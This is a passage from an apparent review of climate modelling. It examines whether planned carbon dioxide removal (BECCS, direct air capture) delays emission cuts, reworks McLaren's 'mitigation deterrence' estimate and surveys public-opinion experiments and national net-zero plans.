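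The result is so extreme because the model has to meet its target. If emissions fall slowly in the 2020s and removal then fails, the model cannot keep to the 1.75 °C budget, so the algorithm has to cut emissions early to guard against failure. With a looser 2 °C budget, failure is expensive but the target remains within reach, so the extra early cuts are smaller. Across all the cases, a 20% chance of failure calls for an extra cut of 3 to 17 billion tonnes in 2030. A real government could decide to miss its target by a tenth of a degree, and would then have less reason to hedge than the 17 billion tonne figure implies. Even so, treating uncertain removal as certain clearly biases the answer towards delay.

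The last experiment follows planners who can't see far ahead. If they keep expecting removal within ten years and it never becomes available, they exceed the budget by more than 400 billion tonnes and the temperature limit by about 0.3 °C. If they instead cut emissions as though removal will never be available, then add it once it proves to work, they remove another 825 billion tonnes and bring warming down to about 1.2 °C by 2100. The total discounted cost is only 20% higher than meeting the 1.75 °C target without removal. The temperature therefore depends heavily on whether governments use removal to replace emission cuts or to add to them.

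### Direct air capture in two models

Realmonte, Drouet and colleagues (2019), in *An inter-model assessment of the role of direct air capture*, ran TIAM-Grantham and a second model, WITCH, which puts more emphasis on the wider economy. They compared a world with new forests and BECCS to one that also has direct air capture. They let direct air capture grow by up to 20% a year, to a maximum of 30 billion tonnes a year.

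In models with a 1.5 °C target, including direct air capture raised emissions in 2030 by 10–30 billion tonnes. In TIAM-Grantham, electricity generation in 2030 was then much the same as with no climate policy. Without direct air capture, half of all electricity had to come from variable sources such as wind and solar by that year. Direct air capture also delayed the end of fossil-fuelled electricity until after 2050. It mainly replaced emission cuts and mostly added to other kinds of removal, although it reduced BECCS by 20–37%.

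The cost and energy use of direct air capture made little difference to how much of it the models built, as the worked example would suggest. The limit on its growth mattered much more. Realmonte and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the results rather arbitrary, because there is no obvious natural limit on how fast the industry could expand.

Realmonte and colleagues also tested what happens if the world follows the path with direct air capture until 2050 and then cannot install any. If emissions fall by 2–5% a year after that, the world emits an extra 600 to 1,200 billion tonnes by 2100. They estimate that this would cause 0.15–0.8 °C of extra warming. The upper figure combines the most emissions with a high estimate of how strongly the climate responds. With the central estimate of 0.45 °C per 1,000 billion tonnes, the range is roughly 0.3–0.5 °C. The test also rules out new BECCS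 plants and forests after 2050, so it overstates the damage if only direct air capture fails.

### A European comparison that mixes two models

A 2017 study of the European Union's energy system by Rodriguez and colleagues gives a much more striking example. McLaren (2020), in *Quantifying the potential scale of mitigation deterrence from greenhouse gas removal techniques*, cites it in estimating how much carbon such trades put at risk. The target is to cut emissions to 80% below their 1990 level by 2050. In McLaren's account, making BECCS available shrinks the cut in buildings from 87% to 36%, in industry from 78% to 65%, and in transport from 61% to about 10%. Almost 90% of the CO2 that BECCS removes replaces emission cuts in these three sectors.

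But these figures come from two different models. Solano and Drummond, in the earlier report on the same modelling work, list both sets and their sources. The larger cuts are from the European Commission's *Energy Roadmap 2050*, which used a model called PRIMES and did not include BECCS. The smaller cuts are from a University College London model that did include it.

The two models also differ in other important ways. The London model did not include options for better building insulation or for moving traffic from road to rail, and its consumers did not use less energy when the price rose. Solano and Drummond give these omissions as major reasons for the small cuts in buildings and transport. The comparison therefore can't support the claim that BECCS replaced cuts almost tonne for tonne.

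When the London model was run without BECCS, it could no longer meet the target after 2040. To get a result, the modellers had to add an imaginary technology that eliminates CO2 at $5,000 a tonne, and this covered nearly 270 million tonnes in 2050. BECCS had removed around 800 million tonnes in the original run. Without it, homes, businesses and transport all invested considerably more in cutting emissions, and wind and solar supplied 40% of electricity instead of 30%. So BECCS replaced some cuts, but probably fewer than McLaren's figure implies.

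A model that fails to find a solution also doesn't prove that the target is impossible. Solano and Drummond cite a comparison of seven European models, all of which met the emissions target without BECCS. The option to reduce energy demand makes this much easier. Removal can therefore look essential because the modeller left out other options.

### How much removal is feasible

Early modelling often assumed far more removal than anyone has shown how to build. Removing 30 billion tonnes a year, as in Realmonte and colleagues' study, would take about 30,000 large plants or 30 million small units. Running them could require about 300 exajoules a year by 2100, around a quarter of the world's energy demand then. Chatterjee and Huang (2020) objected to these requirements in *Unrealistic energy and materials requirement for direct air capture*. In their 2020 reply, Realmonte and colleagues agreed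 that a realistic role for direct air capture could not be determined without assessing its energy and material needs.

A more recent paper, *Short-term action is key for gigaton-scale Direct Air Capture by 2050* (Zurbriggen, Brazzola and colleagues, 2026), estimates how much direct air capture there would be in 2050 if it grew like one of three earlier technologies. It uses many simulations with different starting capacities, growth rates and levels of demand. The table gives the middle result for each case, in millions of tonnes of CO2 a year.

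| Growth similar to | Typical yearly growth | 2050, without extra policy | 2050, with strong policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liquefied natural gas | 4% | 20 | 180 |
| Ammonia production | 11% | 70 | 600 |
| Wind power | 20% | 250 | 1,600 |

The median result reaches at least a billion tonnes of carbon removal a year only with strong policy and growth as fast as wind power's. Even that would be a modest share of the 7–9 billion tonnes a year that the world may need from all removal methods at net zero.

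The starting point may be optimistic too. Direct air capture plants worldwide captured about 10,000 tonnes in 2024. The cases without extra policy start at an average of 8.8 million tonnes in 2030, nearly 900 times as much, based largely on companies' plans. The strong-policy cases start at ten times that amount. The record of carbon capture projects gives little reason to expect developers to build everything they have announced.

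The results do not rule out much larger amounts later in the century. Zurbriggen and colleagues, who call the study a "what-if experiment", assumed that long-term demand would be at most 5.1 billion tonnes a year, so their model could never reach 30 billion however fast the industry grew. The most useful finding is that early growth matters much more than promises of future demand. A tenfold increase in capacity by 2030 raised the middle result for 2050 about sevenfold, to around 500 million tonnes, while firmer promises raised it by 5% at most. A government that wants a lot of removal in 2050 therefore has to pay for plants now, because setting a target for later does very little.

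Storage space also limits carbon removal. *A prudent planetary limit for geologic carbon storage* (Gidden, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) estimates that about 1,460 billion tonnes of safe capacity remains after excluding places where storage would be too risky, such as those prone to earthquakes. Using all of it for removal would lower global temperature by about 0.7 °C. At 30 billion tonnes a year, removal would fill the space in less than fifty years, and every tonne that a coal or gas plant stores leaves less room for removal. When Realmonte and colleagues restricted storage in their models, the cheapest route shifted back towards emission cuts, with less BECCS and conventional carbon capture, more renewable electricity and roughly double the carbon price.

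### A gamble or an exploration of options

In "The trouble with negative emissions", a 2016 article in *Science*, the climate scientists Kevin Anderson and Glen Peters attacked the reliance on future carbon removal. Some people had defended it as insurance against failing to cut emissions in time, but Anderson and Peters called it "an unjust and high-stakes gamble". It was a gamble because the removal itself might fail after governments had already used it to justify higher emissions, and unjust because poor people and future generations would suffer most if it did. They accepted research into removal, and even its use, but wanted governments to plan their emission cuts as though it would not work on a large scale.

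Modellers usually answer that their scenarios explore options and are not forecasts. Solano and Drummond say that their results are only the cheapest path under their assumptions, and they call the future of BECCS the study's most significant technical uncertainty. Realmonte and colleagues recommend developing direct air capture "without easing near-term mitigation efforts", although in their models direct air capture saves money by allowing those efforts to ease.

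This defence works well for any single scenario, because "if removal grows this fast, this is the cheapest path" can be true even if removal never grows. It is less convincing for the scenarios as a group. Almost all scenarios that limit warming to 1.5 °C use some removal, and most low-carbon scenarios treat its future availability as certain, according to Grant and colleagues. Someone who reads a hundred scenarios with the same assumption could easily mistake their agreement for evidence that the assumption is true. Modellers can fix much of this by publishing runs in which removal may fail, as Grant and colleagues did.

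Their results also suggest that Anderson and Peters's advice, to plan as though removal will never work on a large scale, is close to the best plan for a tight target that governments are determined to meet. For a looser target, the advice is probably too cautious, since the extra cuts are expensive and some removal is likely to become available.

Peters later worked with Johansson, Azar and others on *The role of negative carbon emissions in reaching the Paris climate targets* (2020), which found in two models that how far net emissions fall below zero depends largely on how modellers write the target. For example, a carbon budget that applies only to the total in 2100 lets emissions overshoot it for decades, while one that applies in every year does not.

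### Targets, models and promises since 1992

McLaren and Markusson, in *The co-evolution of technological promises, modelling, policies and climate change targets*, argue that this is part of a longer pattern. They divide climate policy since about 1990 into five phases. In each, governments and scientists expressed the goal differently, modellers had new methods, and new technologies were promised as a way to make the goal affordable.

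| Goal | Main event | New modelling | Promised technologies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stabilise greenhouse gases | Rio, 1992 | First climate–economy models | Nuclear power, forests |
| Percentage emission cuts | Kyoto, 1997 | Scenarios of growth and emissions | Efficiency, switching fuels, carbon capture |
| A limit on CO2 in the air | Copenhagen, 2009 | Models that aim for a set concentration | Carbon capture, BECCS |
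| Carbon budgets | Durban, 2011, and Doha, 2012 | Carbon-budget models | Removal to balance residual emissions |
| Temperature limits | Paris, 2015 | Models that link budgets to temperature | Removal to reverse overshoot, reflecting sunlight |

*A brief history of climate targets and technological promises* (McLaren, 2020) calls promised fixes such as carbon capture "technologies of prevarication". In its account, modellers added carbon capture because it made the target cheaper to reach, and the models then projected slower emission cuts in the near term. Emissions kept rising and companies built few capture plants. With less time left, the models could no longer reach the target without capture, so an option added to lower costs became a central part of most scenarios. Bioenergy with carbon capture and storage (BECCS) followed easily because the models already contained both bioenergy and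 carbon capture. This process can delay emission cuts even if nobody involved wants delay.

The history combines three causal claims, some better supported than others. The first, that targets and modelling methods affect how much future technology a scenario contains, is well established because the amount of carbon removal changed when researchers varied the target, the discount rate or the list of technologies.

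The second is that delay increases the amount of removal promised, and there is good evidence for this too. Every year of high emissions uses up more of the carbon budget, until a modeller can meet the target only by adding removal. Neither of the models Realmonte and colleagues used could meet the 1.5 °C budget with new forests as the only form of removal.

The delay argument depends on the third claim, that the promises cause governments to delay. McLaren and Markusson support it mostly with a sequence of events. They concede that the patterns are "not tightly correlated", since official targets tend to lag behind the science, and they take most of their national examples from Britain. Britain is an awkward choice because it has roughly halved its emissions since 1990 and closed its last coal power station in 2024. It might have moved faster without the promises, but they don't compare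 it with a country that didn't believe them.

Some of the changes also have simpler explanations. Carbon budgets became popular after scientists found that warming depends mainly on the total amount of CO2 emitted, which they would presumably have discovered whichever technologies were being promoted at the time. The list of technologies also consists mostly of disappointments, which makes it seem that technological promises lead to disappointment. Wind and solar power were promises in the 1990s too, but they don't have a phase of their own, perhaps because they succeeded.

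McLaren and Markusson expect modellers to turn next to reflecting sunlight back into space, which could lower temperatures directly. That would fit their theory, but it would fit the simpler explanation that the carbon budget ran out equally well. To show that promises cause delay, researchers would have to compare people or governments that expect removal with similar ones that don't.

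## Mitigation deterrence: definition, three forms and estimated size

Researchers call the delay that such a comparison would test for "mitigation deterrence". In 2020 McLaren estimated that, if nearly everything went wrong, it could add up to 545 billion tonnes of carbon to the air by 2100, enough for as much as 1.4 °C of extra warming.

### What counts as deterrence

In *Towards a cultural political economy of mitigation deterrence by Negative Emissions Technologies*, Markusson, McLaren and Tyfield (2018) define mitigation deterrence as "the prospect of reduced or delayed mitigation" that results from introducing or considering another climate measure. They chose the word "prospect" because people may still be able to prevent the effect. The definition covers both deliberate and unintended delay, and it applies to more than carbon removal. In the 1990s, for example, many people feared that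 preparing for a warmer climate would weaken efforts to prevent warming.

Under this definition, mitigation deterrence can be harmless. Suppose a government plans to spend $400 a tonne on eliminating the last emissions from its cement kilns, and a company then offers reliable, permanent removal for $200. If the government buys removal instead, it gets the same net emissions at half the cost. This counts as mitigation deterrence because removal has led to smaller emission cuts, but it is also a sensible change of plan. In *A critical examination of the climate engineering moral hazard and risk compensation*, Reynolds uses the economics of substitute goods to argue more generally that when a new way to limit climate damage becomes available, doing less of the old one can leave people and the environment better off.

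The change of plan does harm if removal is a worse substitute than the buyer believes. Markusson, McLaren and Tyfield argue that the risk grows with the gap between how well a measure seems to replace emission cuts and how well it really does. The kiln example has no gap because the removal is reliable, permanent and available now. A promise to remove the same tonne in 2060 is a much poorer substitute.

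They also count the other benefits of emission cuts, such as cleaner air, which removing carbon somewhere else doesn't provide. That is reasonable, but a critic who adds enough goals can make almost any substitute look harmful. They expected to be accused of moving the goalposts, and replied that part of the problem was where powerful interests had put them. Net emissions are still the right measure of whether removal leaves the climate worse off.

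Many people call the same worry "moral hazard", a term from insurance. *Geoengineering, climate change scepticism and the ‘moral hazard’ argument* gives the example of a shop owner who is well insured against theft and so takes less care to lock up at night. *What do we mean when we talk about the moral hazard* sets out the strict economic sense, in which insured people take more risks because they no longer bear the full consequences. Carbon removal fits this definition only loosely, because people who emit CO2 already leave most of the damage to others, whether or not anyone ever removes the CO2. Nor is anyone under contract to clean up most of today's emissions in 2070, as an insurer is to pay for stolen goods.

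Risk compensation means that people adjust their behaviour to keep the risk they perceive at about the same level, like a driver who gets better brakes and then drives faster. Unlike moral hazard, it involves no insurer, and the driver bears the risk of a crash. Lin, in *Does Geoengineering Present a Moral Hazard?*, drew on studies of both effects and concluded that large technological interventions in the climate would probably undermine emission cuts. Reynolds considers the evidence on both inconclusive.

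Mitigation deterrence can happen without either. A minister who feels no safer than before might still approve a weaker target for 2035 because the official model includes enough carbon removal after 2050 to make up the difference.

### Three ways that removal could raise emissions

In the simplest form of mitigation deterrence, which McLaren calls "substitution and failure", planners replace emission cuts with removal that then doesn't happen or doesn't last. An airline might keep its older planes and buy credits from a forest that burns down twenty years later. A company might never build the removal machines it promised, or it might sell the captured CO2 to a maker of synthetic fuel, whose customers soon release it by burning the fuel. Markusson, Buck and colleagues describe European Union rules that already allow substitution by letting governments use carbon absorbed by forests and other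 land to offset emissions from transport.

Extra emissions of this kind can't exceed the amount of removal promised, and they are usually smaller because only removal that replaced feasible cuts counts. If planners meant to use removal for emissions that nobody could have avoided, its failure still harms the climate, but the promise didn't deter any cuts.

Removal projects can also cause emissions. A company that grows crops for bioenergy with carbon capture (BECCS) may take over farmland, and farmers may then clear forest elsewhere to grow food. An operator may also use the captured CO2 to produce more oil. McLaren calls these effects "rebounds". The book *Geoengineering* warns against blaming moral hazard for every bad side effect of a policy, and gives the example of people who drive more once their cars use less fuel. Likewise, clearing a forest to replace farmland adds emissions, but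 nobody has done less to cut emissions because of removal, so it doesn't really fit the definition of mitigation deterrence.

The last of McLaren's forms is potentially the largest. Suppose volunteers plant trees that will absorb 100 tonnes of carbon. The volunteers, the organisers, the landowner and a company that buys credits for the trees each feel entitled to emit 100 tonnes in return. Together they emit 400 tonnes, and the trees absorb 100. At most one of the four offsets is real, and McLaren calls the others "imagined".

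Imagined offsets can exceed all the removal ever promised because any number of people can count on the same tonne. They do harm even if removal works perfectly, as in the example, where the trees absorbed every tonne they were supposed to. People can make this mistake without being foolish or dishonest. A steelmaker, an airline and a cement company may each be right that future removal could cover its own emissions, and only adding up their plans shows that they are counting on the same removal.

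In a normal market, if every emitter tried to buy the same removal, it would become so expensive that many would cut their emissions instead. But a company that expects to use removal in 2050 doesn't have to buy it today, or even say how much it will want. Markusson, Buck and colleagues describe a study of the petrochemical industry in which companies presented captured CO2 as a future raw material for plastics, so they didn't need to plan for using less oil.

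### How McLaren reached 545 billion tonnes

McLaren's figures are in tonnes of carbon, each equal to about 3.67 tonnes of CO2. They cover 2020 to 2100 and assume that governments are trying to limit warming to 1.5 °C.

McLaren's estimate for **substitution and failure** is 50 to 229 billion tonnes of carbon. The IPCC's 2018 report on 1.5 °C reviewed scenarios that remove 71 to 281 billion tonnes by 2100, and modelling by Realmonte and colleagues, which includes direct air capture, goes up to 327 billion. McLaren assumes that 70% of removal replaces emission cuts and that all of it fails, so the range runs from 70% of 71 billion to 70% of 327 billion.

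The 70% is a compromise between two calculations. One compares the middle IPCC scenario, which has 199 billion tonnes of removal, with a scenario of extremely ambitious emission cuts, which needs only 46 billion tonnes, all from forests. McLaren treats the difference, 77% of the middle scenario's removal, as removal that replaced feasible cuts, which sets a demanding standard for "feasible". The same method gives 35% for the IPCC scenario with the least removal and 84% for the one with the most.

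The other calculation uses two studies in which modelled emission cuts were 1.7 to 2.45 billion tonnes of carbon a year smaller with removal than without it. McLaren extends this gap over the rest of the century to get about 166 billion tonnes, then divides by 273 billion tonnes of removal and reports 66%. But 166 is only 61% of 273. Elsewhere in the manuscript, McLaren gives the median removal in such scenarios as 166 billion tonnes, which would make the rate 100%. So 70% is a reasonable guess at what happens in models, but the two calculations don't determine it precisely.

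Grant and colleagues provide some separate support for this result. They modelled planners who kept expecting removal that never came, which led to an excess of more than 400 billion tonnes of CO2, or about 110 billion tonnes of carbon. This is well within McLaren's range, though Grant and colleagues also assumed that removal would fail.

**Rebounds** account for 25 to 134 billion tonnes. Up to 55 billion of this comes from land-use change, which McLaren assumes cancels out 10–20% of the carbon that BECCS removes. The other 25 to 79 billion comes from using captured CO2 to extract 470 to 1,070 billion barrels of oil.

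The oil figure contains two simplifications that roughly cancel out. McLaren assumes that every barrel adds to world consumption, which is too pessimistic. But the figure also subtracts the carbon stored with each barrel, although a climate plan that relies on removal has already counted that carbon as removed. If half the barrels are additional and nothing is subtracted, the range is 31 to 83 billion tonnes, close to McLaren's range.

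No one has measured the effect of **imagined offsets**, but McLaren estimates that they could put 182 to 297 billion tonnes of emission cuts at risk. Advocates often suggest that removal might cost less than $100 per tonne of CO2. A company facing a cut that costs $150 a tonne might therefore prefer to wait, so McLaren counts every cut above $100 as vulnerable. McLaren doubts that removal will be this cheap except in special cases, such as capturing CO2 from ethanol plants, but expects the impression of low cost to spread to other methods.

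The calculation has three steps:

1. In a standard scenario called RCP6.0, the world emits about 1,087 billion tonnes of carbon between 2020 and 2100.
2. The IPCC estimated in 2007 that eliminating about half of emissions in 2030 would cost more than $100 a tonne. Half of 1,087 billion is about 543 billion.
3. Some of these emissions don't need cutting, because the carbon budget allows 80 to 176 billion tonnes and planned removal covers another 71 to 281 billion. With the smallest budget and the most removal, 182 billion tonnes of expensive cuts are left. With the largest budget and the least removal, 297 billion are left.

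The third step explains why imagined offsets shrink as substitution grows: the more removal a plan contains, the fewer expensive cuts remain to skip. McLaren therefore combines the low figures for the first two forms with the high figure for the third, and the high figures for the first two with the low figure for the third.

| Billion tonnes of carbon, 2020–2100 | Little removal planned | Middle case | Much removal planned |
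|---|---|---|---|
| Substitution and failure | 50 | 156 | 229 |
| Rebounds | 25 | 71 | 134 |
| Imagined offsets | 297 | 216 | 182 |
| Total (with rounding) | 371 | 444 | 545 |

In the first column, imagined offsets are about four times the 71 billion tonnes of removal in the plan.

The totals equal 31 to 46 years of CO2 emissions at today's rate. At the IPCC's median estimate of 1.65 °C of warming per 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon, they would add 0.6–0.9 °C. McLaren's figure of 1.4 °C combines the highest total with the top of the IPCC's range, 2.57 °C per 1,000 billion tonnes. The middle estimates for the total and for the warming per tonne give about 0.7 °C.

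The highest total, 545 billion tonnes, also mixes two sources. The 229 billion is based on 327 billion tonnes of removal, but the 182 billion for imagined offsets is based on only 281 billion. Using 327 billion for both lowers imagined offsets to 136 billion and the total to 499 billion. McLaren gives 513 billion when using only the IPCC's removal figures. The top of the range should therefore be closer to 500 billion.

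### Why the total is a worst case

McLaren calls the result a "plausible worst-case", meant to estimate how large the effect could be and not how likely it is. The-estimate assumes that people keep believing in removal for 70 or 80 years while it delivers nothing. McLaren defends this assumption by pointing to nuclear fusion, which is still supposed to be 30 to 50 years away after decades of research. But the prospect of fusion hasn't led governments to spend 80 years closing fewer coal plants, and some removal methods, such as planting forests, already work.

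Partial success with removal would make a big difference to total emissions. The table uses the middle IPCC scenario, with 199 billion tonnes of removal, and assumes that 70% of it, or 139 billion tonnes, replaces emission cuts. It compares total emissions with those in a world with those cuts and no removal.

| Share of promised removal delivered | Change in net emissions, billion tonnes of carbon |
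|---|---|
| None | 139 higher |
| Half | 40 higher |
| 70% | No change |
| All | 60 lower |

Complete failure also conflicts with the rebounds, because a removal industry that never exists can't take over farmland or supply CO2 to oil fields. McLaren accepts this and suggests that the worst case would be an industry that starts operating and then fails. But such an industry would have removed some carbon first, so the two forms can't both reach their maximum. Leaving out the rebounds reduces the total to between 347 and 411 billion tonnes.

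The estimate for imagined offsets has a deeper problem. McLaren's formula measures how many expensive cuts a 1.5 °C plan contains, but it doesn't include how much promises of removal affect anyone's decisions. If nobody had planned or promised any removal, the formula would give its highest result, 367 to 463 billion tonnes, because all the expensive cuts would still be there to skip. Yet nobody could skip a cut because of a technology they had never heard of.

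The result also depends heavily on what the world would otherwise emit. Under RCP8.5, a scenario with much higher emissions, imagined offsets rise to between 709 and 823 billion tonnes, but McLaren leaves these figures out of the total. If annual emissions stayed at today's level until 2100, they would add up to about 950 billion tonnes of carbon, and imagined offsets would fall to roughly 114 to 228 billion. The cost estimate dates from 2007 and covers only 2030. Solar and wind power have become much cheaper since 2007, so fewer cuts may now cost more than $100 a tonne.

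Even a perfect emissions forecast wouldn't show what governments would have done without the prospect of removal. McLaren's estimate assumes they would have made every cut in a 1.5 °C plan, including the most expensive ones. Like the model runs without removal, that plan is an ideal, probably much stricter than anything removal could displace in practice. But critics can't observe what governments would have done either, so they can't prove the effect is small.

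McLaren also leaves out ways removal could help. Governments might cut emissions faster because removal gives them hope of still meeting a climate target, or because they are alarmed at how much farmland large-scale removal would need. Better equipment for direct air capture could also make it cheaper to capture CO2 at factories. McLaren justifies leaving these effects out by arguing that models already include some of them as falling costs, and that researchers should examine the worst case for a technology with such risks.

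That is a fair way to study a risk, but it leaves out the possible benefit. In the scenario where Grant and colleagues added removal to unchanged emission cuts, it took an extra 825 billion tonnes of CO2 (225 billion tonnes of carbon) out of the air. That is almost as much carbon as substitution and failure would add in McLaren's highest estimate. Ampah and colleagues recommend that governments require emission cuts and near-term removal separately, which would make it more likely that removal adds to emission cuts instead of replacing them.

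### What the figures are good for

The estimate works best as a stress test for policy. Separate targets for emissions cuts and carbon removal, which McLaren also supports, would stop governments from formally swapping one for the other. Paying companies for carbon they have stored, not just captured, would reduce the risk that they sell it to make fuel. Better monitoring would make it harder for several people to claim the same tonne.

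Distinguishing the three forms also helps to show when a remedy for one could worsen another. For example, modellers could prevent late removal from replacing early cuts by forbidding their scenarios to exceed the temperature limit, even temporarily. But McLaren points out that this might also bring removal projects forward, which could increase rebounds, and reduce the total removal planned, which would leave more expensive cuts for people to skip.

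McLaren assumed that deterrence would happen, so the figures are not evidence for step 2 of the delay argument, that a fix or its promise displaces change that would otherwise have happened. *Beyond ‘doing both’*, a later paper that Markusson co-wrote, blurs this by stating that mitigation deterrence "could be causing" an overshoot of 0.3–1.5 °C. It cites McLaren, and also Grant and colleagues, but both of those papers calculated warming by 2100 in imagined futures where removal fails, and neither measured an effect on today's emissions. The upper figure of 1.5 °C is also slightly higher than McLaren's.

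The figures do not justify abandoning carbon removal either. McLaren rejects that conclusion and expects the world to need some removal to meet its climate goals.

To turn the worst case into a forecast, researchers would need to know what share of the vulnerable cuts people give up because they expect removal. In McLaren's middle case, 216 billion tonnes of cuts are vulnerable to imagined offsets. Giving up a tenth of them would add about 0.04 °C of warming, and giving up half would add about 0.18 °C.

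## Evidence on whether the prospect of carbon removal reduces emission cuts

Researchers have tested whether people give up emission cuts because they expect carbon removal. Most of these studies gave some members of the public a text about removal, then asked all participants about climate policy. The effects have been small or absent. The evidence on ministries and companies comes mostly from published plans, workshops and case studies. Much of it is consistent with removal displacing emission cuts, but also with other explanations.

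### Experiments with the public

In 2017 Victoria Campbell-Arvai and three colleagues published an experiment with 984 American adults. Some read about carbon removal in general, and others about BECCS, direct air capture or reforestation. People who read about removal in general, BECCS or direct air capture found climate change less threatening than a control group did. People who felt less threatened were less supportive of policies that cut emissions. The pattern was stronger among conservatives than liberals.

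EPIC, the University of Chicago's energy policy institute, overstated the finding when it announced that knowing about removal could indeed put efforts to cut emissions at risk. The finding concerns an indirect effect, which researchers calculate by multiplying the strengths of two links. Suppose reading about direct air capture lowers perceived threat by 0.2 points, and each point of perceived threat is associated with 0.5 points more support for climate policy. The indirect effect is then 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.1 points less support. If the same text raises support by 0.08 points in some other way, perhaps by making the problem seem more urgent to politicians, overall support falls by only 0.02 points. In the experiment, direct effects of this kind offset part of the indirect effect in some cases. The link between threat and support is also only a correlation, since the researchers chose at random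 who read about removal but not who felt threatened.

Reading about reforestation did not reduce perceived threat, and it increased support for climate policy among conservatives. Kim Wolske, one of the researchers, suggested that people may see forests as more natural, or as removing too little carbon to make much difference. Forests provide nearly all of today's carbon removal, so the method people are most likely to come across seems to be the least reassuring.

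*Moral hazard or not?* (Hart, Campbell-Arvai and colleagues, 2022) reports two later experiments by the same four researchers, which are also described in CLOSUP's *U-M study finds discussing carbon dioxide removal does not limit climate policy* (2022). One added a message about removal to a national survey. The other used four groups to separate the effects of reading about removal, reading about the damage from climate change, and reading about both. This tested whether removal reassures people only when they aren't reminded of heatwaves and floods. The effect of the removal message was very small in some tests and absent in others, even when people also read about the damage. Sol Hart concluded that people who communicate with the public "shouldn't be overly concerned" about mentioning removal. This result deserves more weight than the 2017 one because it comes from two further experiments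 by the team that first reported the effect.

In *Presenting balanced geoengineering information has little effect on mitigation engagement*, Merk and Wagner measured what people did rather than what they said. They ran Facebook adverts for a large American environmental group and counted how many users liked the group's page or signed up for its newsletter. In three experiments with about 340,000 observations, adverts that mentioned carbon removal or reflecting sunlight did about as well as adverts about cutting emissions, except when the message or the messenger was extreme.

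The sample is less informative than its size suggests because likes are rare. In the experiment that covered only reflecting sunlight, 171,607 users saw an advert and 3,229 liked the page. In the largest audience, 1.61% of users who saw a calm message about reflecting sunlight liked the page, compared with 1.76% for the matching message about clean technology. With roughly 16,000 users seeing each message, the true difference could be anything from about a quarter fewer likes to a little under a tenth more. It is also unclear why users liked the page, since they might want to reflect sunlight or might trust the group to oppose it.

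Studies of reflecting sunlight should be a harder test than studies of carbon removal of whether a technological fix weakens support for emission cuts, because reflecting sunlight could lower temperatures while emissions stay high. Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo (2024), in *Moral hazards and solar radiation management*, told some members of a representative sample of 2,284 Americans about it. They then measured donations to climate charities, clicks on petition links, support for a carbon tax and intentions to reduce personal emissions, and found no significant effect on what people did or said. Austin and Converse (2021), in *In search of weakened resolve*, also found no significant change in Americans' commitment to cutting emissions after they read a news article about reflecting sunlight.

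Merk and Wagner cite an earlier experiment that found the opposite effect. Among about 650 people, those who learned about reflecting sunlight to cool the planet spent more of their own money on carbon offsets, possibly because the idea frightened them. Carbon removal is less alarming, so it may not produce the same reaction.

But the effect depends on how the technology is described. In 2019 Kaitlin Raimi, who worked on both removal studies, and several colleagues found that a very optimistic description of reflecting sunlight, which implied that people would hardly have to do anything else, reduced Americans' support for cutting emissions. A more moderate description did not. Researchers mostly test balanced texts because that is how scientists would describe the technology. An oil company's advertising is probably closer to the optimistic version, so the experiments may understate the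 effect of real promotion.

### Why surveys of the public say little about firms and ministries

These experiments test one way that the prospect of carbon removal could weaken climate policy, in which voters hear about removal, worry less and let politicians do less. They suggest that this effect is small when voters get balanced information. Ministries and companies could still abandon emission cuts without any change in public opinion.

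Surveys of attitudes can miss the effect of carbon removal on company decisions. Suppose all the directors of a steel company want rapid emission cuts, but a low-carbon furnace would cost $1 billion now and the law lets the company meet its 2045 target with removal instead. The directors may postpone the furnace because their competitors will postpone theirs. The option of removal would then have changed the company's decision, but a survey would still find that the directors want rapid cuts.

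*Navigating the ‘moral hazard’ argument in synthetic biology’s application* raises a similar problem for another technology. An institution's incentives can lead to decisions that even surveys of its own staff wouldn't predict. People who plan to take advantage of a new technology also have a reason to hide their plans.

People in the control group don't read the text about carbon removal, but they live in a country whose climate targets and official models may have included removal for years. The experiment therefore measures the effect of reading a few more paragraphs about removal and can't measure any effect that two decades of promises have already had.

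Carton and colleagues found that this difference between individuals and institutions explains much of the disagreement among researchers. Those who take an individualistic approach, in the review's terms, look for changes in people's attitudes or choices and tend to define deterrence narrowly. Those who take a structural approach ask how removal affects the wider political and economic system, including the policies governments adopt and the industries they protect. The two groups can therefore accept the same experimental results but disagree about whether deterrence is happening.

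Carton and colleagues favour the structural approach and argue that researchers should accept a wider range of evidence of delay. They are right that attitude surveys leave out most of what matters. But far more practices could delay cuts than have been shown to, so researchers who count every such practice as evidence will find deterrence almost everywhere.

Researchers also disagree about what removal might deter. Markusson and colleagues point out that the IPCC's definition of mitigation includes enhancing carbon sinks, so some removal counts as mitigation. Some of the studies they review are instead about whether removal delays the end of fossil fuels or a move away from livestock farming. If a country met its emissions target on time but kept its oil refineries open, some researchers would count it as a case of deterrence and others as a success.

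### National and company plans

A 2023 study in *Nature Climate Change* by Holly Jean Buck and colleagues examined the long-term climate strategies that 50 countries had submitted to the UN. According to the University of Copenhagen (2023), where one of the researchers works, these plans would leave the world emitting 12 billion tonnes of CO2 a year in 2050, which countries would then have to remove. That is more than a quarter of today's annual emissions, about 6,000 times what BECCS, direct air capture and other newer methods remove now, and well above the 7–9 billion tonnes a year that the world may need to remove by all methods at net zero.

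Much of this removal is implied rather than planned. In *Countries need to provide clarity on the role of carbon dioxide removal*, Lamb et al. (2024) were still asking governments to explain how much removal they intended to use. *The carbon dioxide removal gap*, a related study, found that countries propose less removal than temperature targets require. Governments may therefore be planning for large remaining emissions without arranging the removal to balance them.

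Kenneth Möllersten and Michael Obersteiner, two of the people who first proposed BECCS in 2001, consider this reliance a mistake. According to the Environmental Change Institute's *The scientists who popularized carbon capture have a warning about it*, they meant BECCS to cancel past emissions, not to replace cuts in fossil fuels, and they believe relying on it leads to overconfidence and delay. They know the technology well, but their warning is a judgement about politics, which the plans alone can't confirm.

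In net-zero plans, countries that plan more removal always plan weaker cuts, because planned removal has to match remaining emissions. Comparing the two therefore can't show whether the prospect of removal reduces cuts. The table shows two imaginary countries that each emit 100 units a year today.

| Units a year in 2050 | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Planned removal | 5 | 20 |
| Planned remaining emissions | 5 | 20 |
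| Emissions if nobody had thought of removal, and removal had displaced B's cuts | 5 | 5 |
| Emissions if nobody had thought of removal, and B's emissions were simply harder to cut | 5 | 20 |

The published plans contain only the top two rows, so they look the same whether removal displaced 15 units of cuts in country B or none.

A better test would compare the removal that countries plan for 2050 with their targets for cutting emissions by 2035, because these two don't have to balance. But a country with many cattle and large forests might plan a lot of removal and also cut slowly, for reasons unrelated to the promise of removal. A government might also decide on slow cuts first and add removal later so that its net-zero target still adds up, in which case the removal would make a weak plan look better but wouldn't have caused the slow cuts.

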